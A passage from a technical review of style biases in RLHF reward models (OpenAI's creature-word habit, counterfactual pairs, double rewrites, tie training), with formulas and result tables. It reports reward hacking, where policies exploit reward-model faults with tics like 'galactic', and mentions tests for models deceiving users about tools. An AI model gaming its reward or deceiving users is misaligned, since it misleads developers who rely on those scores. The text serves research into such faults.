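OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after March. OpenAI attributes this to retiring the personality, so the drop does not show whether the changes to training worked.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes from the file OpenAI published, forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's query clearly calls for one. Slashdot reported that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions and is absent from the instructions for earlier models.

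A prompt suppresses a habit without removing it. OpenAI acknowledged this when it published a command that deletes the ban for anyone who wants the creatures back. An instruction may also fail to suppress a trained habit completely. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then told it in a system prompt to refuse them, and it still accepted 26 per cent. The ban also overcorrects slightly, because it discourages every animal metaphor to stop a few.

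Zhao and colleagues tested a way to limit the spread. While training a model under one prompt, they penalized any change in its answers under the default prompt. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39 to 4.5 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61 per cent. A developer might use this penalty to keep a playful personality without spreading its mannerisms to other prompts, but it would not correct a reward that favoured the wrong thing within that personality.

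It is unclear whether the repairs reduced the underlying bias or moved it to other words. OpenAI's figures cover only mentions of creatures, and other playful metaphors or verbal habits may have become more common as those mentions declined. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that the company never returns to users' original complaint, which was about overfamiliarity. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described another possible tic, unprompted swearing, which the writer's colleagues and some Reddit users had also noticed. The article gives no counts, and no evidence links the swearing to the goblin repairs.

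OpenAI appears not to have published goblin figures for any model after GPT-5.5, although it now has a method that could supply them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, deleting the old model's answer and having an unreleased model write a new one. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), reports forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. All 20 kinds are either disallowed content or misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools, and the search for new problems was also limited to misalignment.

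OpenAI notes that the same technique could measure any property of a model's answers that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. Use of "goblin" rose by a factor of 2.75 after GPT-5.1. That increase was large enough for such a forecast to catch, if the word was already common enough and someone had thought to count it.

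## Counterfactual pairs: teaching a reward model that padded answers lose

Counterfactual pairs differ in a single style feature, so they could have helped OpenAI separate the goblins from the playful tone around them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such pairs to measure how strongly reward models favour a style, then used a modified kind of pair to train the preference away.

They chose five features that are common in chatbots' writing: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example about exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is only that it "supports health, and enhances well-being".

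### Why one rewrite is not enough

A language model asked to add jargon to a plain answer rarely changes only the jargon. It may also correct spelling, smooth the grammar and tidy the layout, and any of these changes may affect a reward model's score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem with a feature that shouldn't affect the score: whether a film review begins with a vowel. In one version of the test, they added typos to 30 per cent of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, left the other reviews clean, and had GPT-4o change how each review began. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. Anyone comparing the two versions would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

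Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the clean version so that it began with a vowel again, and the result also scored −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so the difference between them, zero, reflected only the opening letter. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimate is

effect = score(answer with the feature added) − score(answer with the feature added, then removed)

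averaged over many answers. The original answer's score plays no part.

This average is correct if the accidental changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. Fixing typos meets the first condition because GPT-4o does it whatever the instruction, but other changes may not. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give for vagueness, the vague answer is a bulleted list with eight headings, while the specific answers are in ordinary paragraphs. A reward model could prefer the list for its layout alone.

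Rewriting twice can also change how well an attempt to remove bias appears to have worked. On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than by comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from that cruder comparison. One of the models had been retrained by the company NCSOFT to remove length bias and other faults. By the double-rewrite estimate, the retraining had achieved less than it seemed to, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

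### Measuring the preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite it again to take the feature out. The two rewrites formed the pair. To lengthen an answer, for instance, the instruction was to make it longer "but change *nothing* else". (Where the instruction for removing lists should be, their appendix prints the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a copying slip, since pairs made that way would hardly differ in layout.)

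Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, because a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault there.

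The researchers tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs. They also gave the test pairs to three chatbots often used as automatic judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people voted on each test pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators voted on four of the features, but the researchers voted on vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise.

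For pair *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let *h*ᵢ be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. The bracket 1[*d*ᵢ > 0] equals 1 when the reward model prefers that version and 0 when it doesn't. Over *N* pairs,

skew = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*d*ᵢ > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/*N*) Σ | 1[*d*ᵢ > 0] − *h*ᵢ |

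A reward model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer jargon in 20 pairs out of 100 and the reward model prefers it in a different 20, its skew matches theirs exactly, but its miscalibration rate is 40 per cent.

### What the reward models preferred

Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The rate was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness and lowest for structure, where models and people both usually chose the list. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 per cent of the time. The chatbot judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

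Whether the reward models are biased toward jargon depends heavily on the standard used. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs, which is close to an even split. This counts as a bias only because people preferred that answer in just 20.9 per cent of pairs.

The team also measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. For length alone, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model, so the model had a strong tendency to score longer answers higher, even though people slightly preferred shorter ones.

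To find the source of the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list won 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4 per cent of the time. As with length, a slight imbalance like this is enough to determine which version scores higher.

But a preference for jargon in the training data can't explain why the jargon-heavy answer won 54.4 per cent of the time there and only 20.9 per cent in the test. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs. Leakage, which Moya and colleagues analysed, could also explain the gap. In ordinary pairs, the answer with more technical terms may be better informed, but in a counterfactual pair it has no such advantage.

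The human votes are themselves uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues leave out ties and three-way splits, then report agreement rates that count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The rate for length was 71.9 per cent, so all three people agreed on only about 16 per cent of those pairs. Three coin tosses agree 25 per cent of the time, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the voters could also declare a tie. For vagueness, about 57 per cent of votes were unanimous. A reward model can't match a majority that would probably change with three different voters, so some of the miscalibration for length is noise that no training could remove.

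### Making the padded answer lose

The correction uses the ordinary training loss on new preference pairs made from the Skywork data. The team looks for pairs in which neither answer shows the target feature. GPT-4o then adds the feature to the rejected answer, and the label stays the same.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The starch slowly hardens as the loaf sits, even in a sealed bag. A few minutes in a hot oven will soften it again. |
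| Rejected, as collected | It dries out. Keep it in the fridge and it will stay soft. |
| Rejected, with jargon added | Staling results from progressive moisture desorption in the crumb matrix. Refrigerated storage preserves the loaf's viscoelastic softness. |

In the new training pair, the first answer is marked as chosen and the third as rejected. The third answer now looks like an expert wrote it, but it is still wrong, since bread goes stale faster in a fridge.

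Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 points and the original rejected answer 1.0, and adds 0.8 for jargon. Rewriting the rejected answer with jargon raises its score to 1.8, so the model gives the chosen answer only a 55 per cent chance of winning. The probability of the wrong outcome is then 0.45, compared with 0.27 for the original pair. This probability determines how strongly a pair pushes the scores apart, so training concentrates on pairs where jargon has raised the rejected answer's score.

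For jargon, the team made 750 pairs like this and added 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to real conversations. It used the same mix for structure. For length and vagueness it made 1,000 pairs each, and for sycophancy 500, without adding ordinary pairs. The team then trained each reward model on its new data three times. The published selection rule for length can't work as written, because it counts the longer answer in any pair as showing the feature, and nearly every pair has a longer answer.

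The weakness of this design is that the answer with the feature always loses. In the bread example, suppose training has reduced the bonus for jargon to zero. The chosen answer now leads by one point, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning under the reward model. But it wins every time in the data, so training starts to penalise jargon, and the penalty has no natural limit unless the data also includes ordinary pairs.

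The 250 ordinary pairs help only a little. Suppose, generously, that all of them differ in jargon and that the jargon-heavy answer wins 54.4 per cent of them. Since jargon loses the other 750 pairs, it wins 136 of the 1,000 and loses 864. A reward model that could detect only jargon would learn a penalty of ln(864/136), or about 1.85 points. The real penalty should be smaller, because the difference in quality explains some of the losses and training stops early. Even so, the training pairs contain no information about how often people like jargon in a fair comparison, and the final penalty depends largely on how long the reward model trains.

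### The results by feature

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration rate (points) | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Averaged across the five features, miscalibration fell by 6.9 points, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Vagueness and jargon account for all of the fall. The rate rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three features.

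Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because the calculation treats the scores before and after training as separate samples when both come from the same pairs. Still, there is only weak evidence that the method changed the models' bias on length, sycophancy or structure. Averaged over the features, the gap between the models' skew and people's fell more clearly, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

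Training seems to have taught the reward models how often to prefer jargon, but not which jargon-heavy answers people prefer. The models' skew fell from 47.5 to 21.7 per cent, almost exactly the human rate of 20.9, which makes jargon look like the greatest success. But the miscalibration rate started above 50 per cent and fell by 17.1 points, so the models still disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs or more. Two judges who independently favoured jargon 21.7 and 20.9 per cent of the time would disagree on 33.5 per cent of pairs. A model that never preferred jargon would disagree with people on only 20.9 per cent.

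Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, because before the training the reward models favoured lists no more often than people did, and favoured flattery less often. If the rises are real, the one for lists is a flaw, but a developer who wants honest answers may prefer a reward model that favours flattery less often than users do.

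A sensible precaution is to measure first and correct only the features that a model favours too much. The team tried something similar by training on a pool of 500 new pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. In the resulting models, skew fell to 45.2 per cent for length, just over 23 for jargon and 38.5 for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, and the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 per cent. Training once on the pooled pairs can evidently reduce three biases nearly as well as training separately for each. However, the team chose these features after seeing the results for each on the same test pairs.

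### What the test pairs can't reveal

Skew and miscalibration depend only on which version scores higher. If training cut a bonus for length from two points to 0.1 on every pair, neither measure would change, even though a padded answer would no longer beat a much better one. A skew of 50 per cent could also hide large bonuses on half the pairs and large penalties on the other half. The original double-rewrite method reports the average change in score, which would reveal the first case. Bharadwaj and colleagues used its way of making pairs but replaced the average with a count.

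The test pairs also closely resemble the training pairs. GPT-4o wrote both from the same instructions for adding the feature, so a reward model might learn to penalize the kind of jargon GPT-4o writes and still reward the jargon a different policy produces.

A subtler problem is that GPT-4o rewrites both versions in the test pairs but only the rejected answer in the training pairs. Any trace of its editing cancels out in the test, but in training that trace appears only in rejected answers. Reber and colleagues warned about this kind of single rewrite. If GPT-4o tidies the grammar while adding jargon, the reward model is also trained to penalize tidy grammar. The test can't detect this, because both of its versions are equally tidy. Rewriting the chosen answer as well, without adding the feature, would remove much of the risk.

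### Pairs in which substance wins

A developer can show a reward model what should win, as well as showing it a style losing. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) vary length and content separately. They used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won. Half kept an answer's meaning and changed its length by adding or cutting filler and repetition. The rest kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details.

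The variants first serve as a test for length bias. Suppose a reward model ranks a long answer A above a short answer B. If A loses to B once it is shortened with its meaning intact, the model's original preference must have depended on length. Kim and colleagues call this a preference flip, and they count a pair as length-biased when more than half of its variants produce one. By this test, 47.43 per cent of the pairs were biased. The figure would presumably be lower for ordinary data, since the sample included only pairs in which the longer answer won.

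Each biased pair then yields two training pairs. In the first, B beats the shortened A. In the second, A beats a version of itself that has the same length but worse content. The second pair addresses the main objection to training only on penalties, because it shows the reward model what to prefer when length can't help. The first pair is more doubtful, because it marks B as better only on the basis that the reward model switched to B once the lengths matched, while the original label favoured A. If A really was better, training on the new pair reinforces the reward model's mistake.

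*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method whose instructions don't mention style. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites a weak answer to improve one of them or a strong answer to make one worse. The reward model is trained to prefer the improved version to the original, and the original to the damaged version. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, so these pairs could teach a length bias. Crome therefore adds ties, in which the same two answers appear under an unrelated question and neither should win.

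Crome's main attraction is that it needs no list of biases. Srivastava and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference collection with and without the new pairs. The pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1 to 85.5 per cent, while an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 83.5. Most of Crome's lead over that method came from safety questions, and Crome scored 3.3 points lower on the harder chat questions.

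The team also tested a version of the model that compares two answers directly, giving it answers with changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrases or irrelevant code. Crome did better than its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was about 20 per cent lower than on the unaltered benchmark, and the earlier method's drop was only slightly larger, at 21.5 per cent. The reward model had become more accurate overall, but wording still affected it a good deal.

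### Biases that nobody listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, start with a feature that researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first tries to find the features. It trains a language model to propose specific reasons why a reward model scored two answers differently, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A second model adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls, and the explainer then trains on these results. In the best case reported, 48 per cent of its explanations passed, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's.

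He and colleagues extracted six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. These included padding, restating the user's own details, mentioning neighbouring topics and using more refined words. In their example of more refined wording, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." A researcher checking only for length, structure and jargon might well miss this bias.

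Somebody still has to decide which of the discovered preferences are faults. He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to filter them, and one of the six that remained was a preference for precise uncertainty ranges. An invented range makes an answer look more trustworthy than it is, but a justified one is useful information. A reward model can't learn this difference from pairs in which the answer with the range always loses.

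The correction in He et al. closely follows Bharadwaj et al., with the bias added to the rejected answer. He et al. also trained a second copy of each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, a comparison that Bharadwaj et al. lacked. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test in which the bad answers contain tricks meant to make the reward model score them above good answers.

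| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60 to 70 per cent of each improvement. In the benchmark's own style category, the targeted pairs did slightly worse than ordinary data on two of the reward models and equally well on the third. Their advantage came from other categories, such as broken reasoning. The improvement in jargon and vagueness wasn't compared with ordinary data in this way, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the counterfactual pairs and how much to further training of any sort. Ordinary data may account for a smaller share of that improvement, since those reward models had already trained on the Skywork data.

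### When a policy uses the corrected scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results can't show whether chatbots would have written better answers. Srivastava and colleagues tested answer selection using best-of-N. They had one policy write between 4 and 32 answers to each prompt, used different reward models to select the best one, and asked GPT-4 to compare the selected answers. With four answers per prompt, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's choice 28 per cent of the time and lost 14 per cent, with the rest tied. With 32 answers, it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent. Ties became less common, but the ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one. This is good evidence that the correction holds up under moderate selection, though GPT-4 has style preferences of its own.

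Kim and colleagues used PPO to train policies against their reward models, and the results show how little an audit set can reveal. They compared their correction with ODIN, which gives quality and length separate outputs. The second column covers only pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer. The last column reports GPT-style automatic judging, which compares each policy's answers with those of a stronger chatbot and adjusts for length.

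| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy when the shorter answer was better | Policy's win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% |

ODIN and the counterfactual method score almost the same on the first two measures, and neither does better than chance. Those scores would not have predicted the third column, where the counterfactual method's policy won three times as often as ODIN's. Compared with the uncorrected reward model, the counterfactual method also cut the average length of the answers by 45 per cent, and its policy still won more often before any adjustment for length. The models are small, with three billion parameters, and it is hard to explain how a reward model near chance on RewardBench could improve a policy so much.

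Training a policy for a long time can also expose reward-model faults that no audit set contains, including some that a researcher listing style biases would be unlikely to think of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to reply as a clinical counsellor and another to write short stories. As the reward rose, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

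Baldo and colleagues then retrained a reward model on the faults they had found, but the policy still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. Continuing to look for faults while the policy trained worked better. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of the policy's answers and could propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge applied the current penalties to each new answer. With these penalties, the policy's scores on outside benchmarks improved for much longer and ended higher than with the reward model alone.

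## Ties: teaching indifference to style

Each training pair in which the padded answer loses lowers the score for padding, even after the reward model has stopped favouring it. Ties avoid this problem. A tie pairs two equally good answers that differ in style, such as instructions for descaling a kettle written as a paragraph and as a numbered list. Each answer wins half the time. The developer either includes the pair twice, once with each answer marked as chosen, or picks the winner at random.

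Let *m* be the reward model's score for the styled answer minus its score for the plain one. The average loss on a tie is

−½ log sigmoid(*m*) − ½ log sigmoid(−*m*)

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. A gap of two points in either direction raises it to 1.13. Training on ties therefore shrinks any bonus or penalty for the style until it reaches zero. If the styled answer is always labeled as worse, the loss is −log sigmoid(−*m*), which keeps falling as that answer's score sinks. The table compares how strongly one training pair of each kind pushes on the gap, ignoring any difference in quality.

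| Current gap (*m*) | Tie | Styled answer always loses |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.48 down | 0.98 down |
| +2 | 0.38 down | 0.88 down |
| 0 | none | 0.50 down |
| −2 | 0.38 up | 0.12 down |

Ties teach indifference to a style, while one-sided pairs teach aversion to it if training goes on long enough. One-sided pairs work faster. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges this but argues that ties nearly match them when the bonus is large. That is true only if a tie included in both orders counts as one example, because per training pair, a tie pushes against the bonus less than half as hard as a one-sided pair.

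Ties also reduce the bias from ordinary pairs without removing it. In the earlier example, people chose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model learned to give it a 0.41-point advantage. If ties between answers of different lengths make up 30 per cent of the training data, the longer answer wins 57 per cent of all pairs and its advantage falls to 0.28 points. The advantage would reach zero only if every pair were a tie, and the reward model would then learn nothing about quality.

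### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The first methods of this kind didn't require anyone to judge whether two answers were equally good. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues paired an answer with a random answer to a different prompt and marked the on-topic one as better. In preliminary experiments, this weakened the link between an answer's score and its length.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, developed the idea into a full method. They built new pairs from each prompt's own two answers and the four answers to two other prompts drawn at random. If only one answer in a new pair belonged to the prompt, that answer won, even if people had originally rejected it. If neither belonged, the pair was a tie. This gave eight pairs with a winner and six ties for every original pair. Across the pairs with a winner, each answer wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under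 other prompts. Any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, therefore wins as often as it loses, without anyone having to identify it first.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. They added only new pairs that an existing reward model got wrong or was unsure about, bringing the total to 2.4 million. Their reward model compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent overall, but it rose 14 points on the harder chat questions and fell four on reasoning.

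The effect on answers was larger. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, while their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5 to 62.8 per cent. For a policy trained with DPO on answers ranked by the reward model, the win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent. In another test, the team planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers. Reward models trained with the recombined pairs were less likely to select answers with that opening.

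However, the ties contributed little to these gains. Without them, the DPO policy's win rate was 51.7 per cent instead of 52.5, and its score on a second benchmark was slightly higher. Most of the improvement must have come from the pairs in which an on-topic answer beat an off-topic one, or from having more than three times as much training data. A tie between two off-topic answers may also be too easy to satisfy, because a reward model can give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still favour longer answers among those that address the prompt.

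Researchers have since used RRM mainly as a baseline and were still comparing new methods with it in 2026. Crome beat it by two points on RewardBench. Crome's lead was 5.3 points when Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models that compare two answers directly, as RRM's own did.

Ties mattered more in the Crome experiments, which also concerned separate reward models. Every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version without them. Ties under unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. When the test answers contained paraphrases or irrelevant additions, the best results came from ties in which a language model had rewritten the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. These ties are closer to what a tie should teach, because both answers address the prompt and differ only in style.

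### Tie training

Moya and colleagues, who identified the two routes by which length gains weight, proposed ties of this closer kind as the remedy. A coin toss decides the winner of each tie, and the tie then enters the training data as an ordinary preference pair, with no change to the loss function.

Their proof assumes that people's preferences don't change when only the style does. As before, it also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that score gaps are small. Under these assumptions, and a technical condition on stability, ties reduce the weight on style. They exert no direct pull on the weight for quality, because quality is the same on both sides. In the simplest case, where every style feature varies equally, the share of the style weight that remains is at most

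*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*)

Here *a* is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and *r* is the variance of the style differences in the ties divided by their variance in the ordinary pairs. With 30 per cent ties and *r* = 1, at most 70 per cent of the weight remains, which matches the fall from 0.41 to 0.28 above. If the ties differ more strongly in style, with *r* = 5, at most 32 per cent remains. Even at that ratio, guaranteeing a 90 per cent cut would require ties to make up nearly two-thirds of the data.

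The researchers first tested ties on linear models, whose scores are weighted sums of features. The weights on style shrank to about a third of their former size, in line with the formula. They then tested the small neural network described earlier, whose accuracy had stayed at about 25 per cent when they reversed the link between style and quality. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 per cent once there were 32,000 training pairs. Ties made little visible difference with small training sets, where most of the error came from having too few examples.

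Finally, they used DPO to train the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby were irrelevant, but in the training data they almost always favoured the better hotel. The table shows how often the model preferred the better hotel when the researchers kept, removed or reversed this link.

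| Training data | Link holds | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so the ten-point difference between them in the last column isn't due to the amount of data. The strongly contrasting ties worked better, as the theory predicts.

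These results concern a DPO policy, so they don't show that a separate reward model trained on ties would produce a better policy. The researchers also created the bias themselves, and *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* leaves the study of wordiness and sycophancy in real data to future work.

The post's most attractive claim is that ties can weaken biases nobody has identified. Unlike one-sided pairs, which target a named feature, varied ties reduce the weight of any feature that differs between the tied answers. The post suggests collecting ties by letting annotators mark two answers as about equally good, or by asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality and then having people or another model check the result.

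Many developers already have suitable pairs but discard them. Llama 3's developers, for instance, removed pairs of similar quality before DPO. There may be a reason for this. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made policies worse at translation and summarization, but that performance did not suffer when they changed the loss to give ties their own probability. They weren't trying to remove a style bias, so their results don't refute tie training.

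### Choosing the ties that push hardest

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth training on. In the simplified model, averaged over the two possible winners, a tie pushes on the style weights by

(β/2) tanh(*m*/2) × style difference

β is the constant that DPO uses to turn changes in log-probability into scores, and for an ordinary reward model it is 1. If the two answers already have the same score, *m* is 0 and there is no push, so training on that tie wastes computation. If *m* is 2, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the push is 0.38β times the style difference. By *m* = 4 the multiplier is 0.48β, close to its maximum of 0.5β, because tanh runs from −1 to 1.

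A large gap is also useful because it suggests that the two answers differ in the style features the model relies on most. The answers are equally good, so the whole gap must come from style. The team's simplest rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score all the candidate ties, keep those with the largest gaps in either direction, and train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the chosen ties. The team proves that no other rule based only on the gaps does better on average, provided that the ties vary in style in the same pattern as the ordinary data and that their total weight in training is small.

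Some ties increase the model's overall reliance on style. Suppose long answers usually have headings, and the model gives one bonus for length and another for headings. A tie between answers that differ only in headings lowers the bonus for headings. But the ordinary pairs still favour long answers with headings, so training can compensate by raising the bonus for length, sometimes by more than the bonus for headings fell. The paper's exact formula for a tie's effect accounts for this. In simulations with a simple linear model, it correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower reliance on style 99.8 per cent of the time. However, the formula needs far more computation than the gaps do, and the gaps alone worked about as well in most of the experiments.

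For the language-model experiments, the team again used DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel choice. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which the safe answer was always the preferred one. The team inserted blue diamond emojis into the answers, usually more into the safe one. Each tie consisted of a safe answer with its diamonds and the same answer without them. The table gives accuracy after training with 500 ties.

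| Test | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, link reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, link removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, link reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis, link removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels with the link reversed was only 30.5 per cent. Choosing ties by their gaps reduced the number needed. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones (60 per cent fewer), and on emojis 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones (a third fewer). A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave similar reductions. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the full pool, and using all 2,000 ties gave the highest accuracy. Selection also reduces only the number of ties used in training, because a developer has to create the whole pool before scoring it.

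The tests that place emojis at random help show whether the bias has gone or reversed. A model that had learned to penalize emojis would do better when the unsafe answers had more of them, but not when the emojis were random. The improvement on both tests is therefore good evidence that the model has become indifferent to emojis.

The team also measured the score gap between versions of the same answer that differed only in the irrelevant details. Training models from the start on ordinary pairs and all 2,000 ties together reduced the typical gap from about 5.2 points to 0.7 on hotels, and from 4.5 to 0.8 on emojis. When the team instead continued training a model that had already learned the bias, accuracy on hotels with the link removed rose from 73.4 to 86.9 per cent, but the typical gap grew slightly, to 5.7 points. The same happened on emojis.

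One possible explanation is that the extra training widened all the score gaps, but the gaps due to quality grew faster than those due to style. The model would then rank answers better while still giving a large bonus for irrelevant details. The same could happen in calibration training, which usually starts from a finished reward model.

### Are the two answers really equal?

In the hotel and emoji tasks, the two sides of a tie were equally good by construction. Outside such tasks, a rewrite meant to change only style can easily drop a caveat or blur an explanation. Srivastava and colleagues warn that even a paraphrase can accidentally change quality. If a pair that differs in quality is used as a tie, the reward model learns to ignore a real difference.

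Choosing ties by their score gaps could make this worse. If a rewrite has lowered an answer's quality, a good reward model will score the two versions far apart, and the selection rule will pick that pair first. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because none of their rewrites affected quality. A sensible precaution would be to have people check the selected pairs before training.

Asking people to declare ties has a different weakness, because the ties preserve the judges' bias. If judges treat extra length as worth 0.4 points of quality, they will call two answers equal when the longer one is really 0.4 points worse. To give those answers equal scores, a reward model has to keep a 0.4-point bonus for length. In the discussion below *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a reader described a better arrangement, in which careful judges identify the ties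 and hasty ones supply the ordinary comparisons. One of the post's authors agreed that such ties can't make a model better than the careful judges, but said they would still reduce its reliance on whatever misleads the hasty ones.

The source of the ties also determines the goal of training. Ties made by rewriting a response without changing its content are meant to leave the reward model with no style preference, while ties judged by ordinary readers are meant to make its preferences match theirs. Ties between a list and a paragraph with the same content would therefore train away a preference for lists, even one that readers share.

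A reward model should not be indifferent to style when the user asks for a particular one. A one-sentence answer and a full page may be equally good responses to a general question about garlic, but not if the user asked for one sentence. The proofs exclude such cases by assuming that style never affects what people prefer. A model with a single weight for length would learn to ignore length on every prompt. A real reward model can take the prompt into account, so a developer could use ties only for prompts that leave the style open and add ordinary pairs in which the response in the requested style is preferred. Neither of the tie-training papers tests this combination.

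## Reweighting and curating the comparisons already collected

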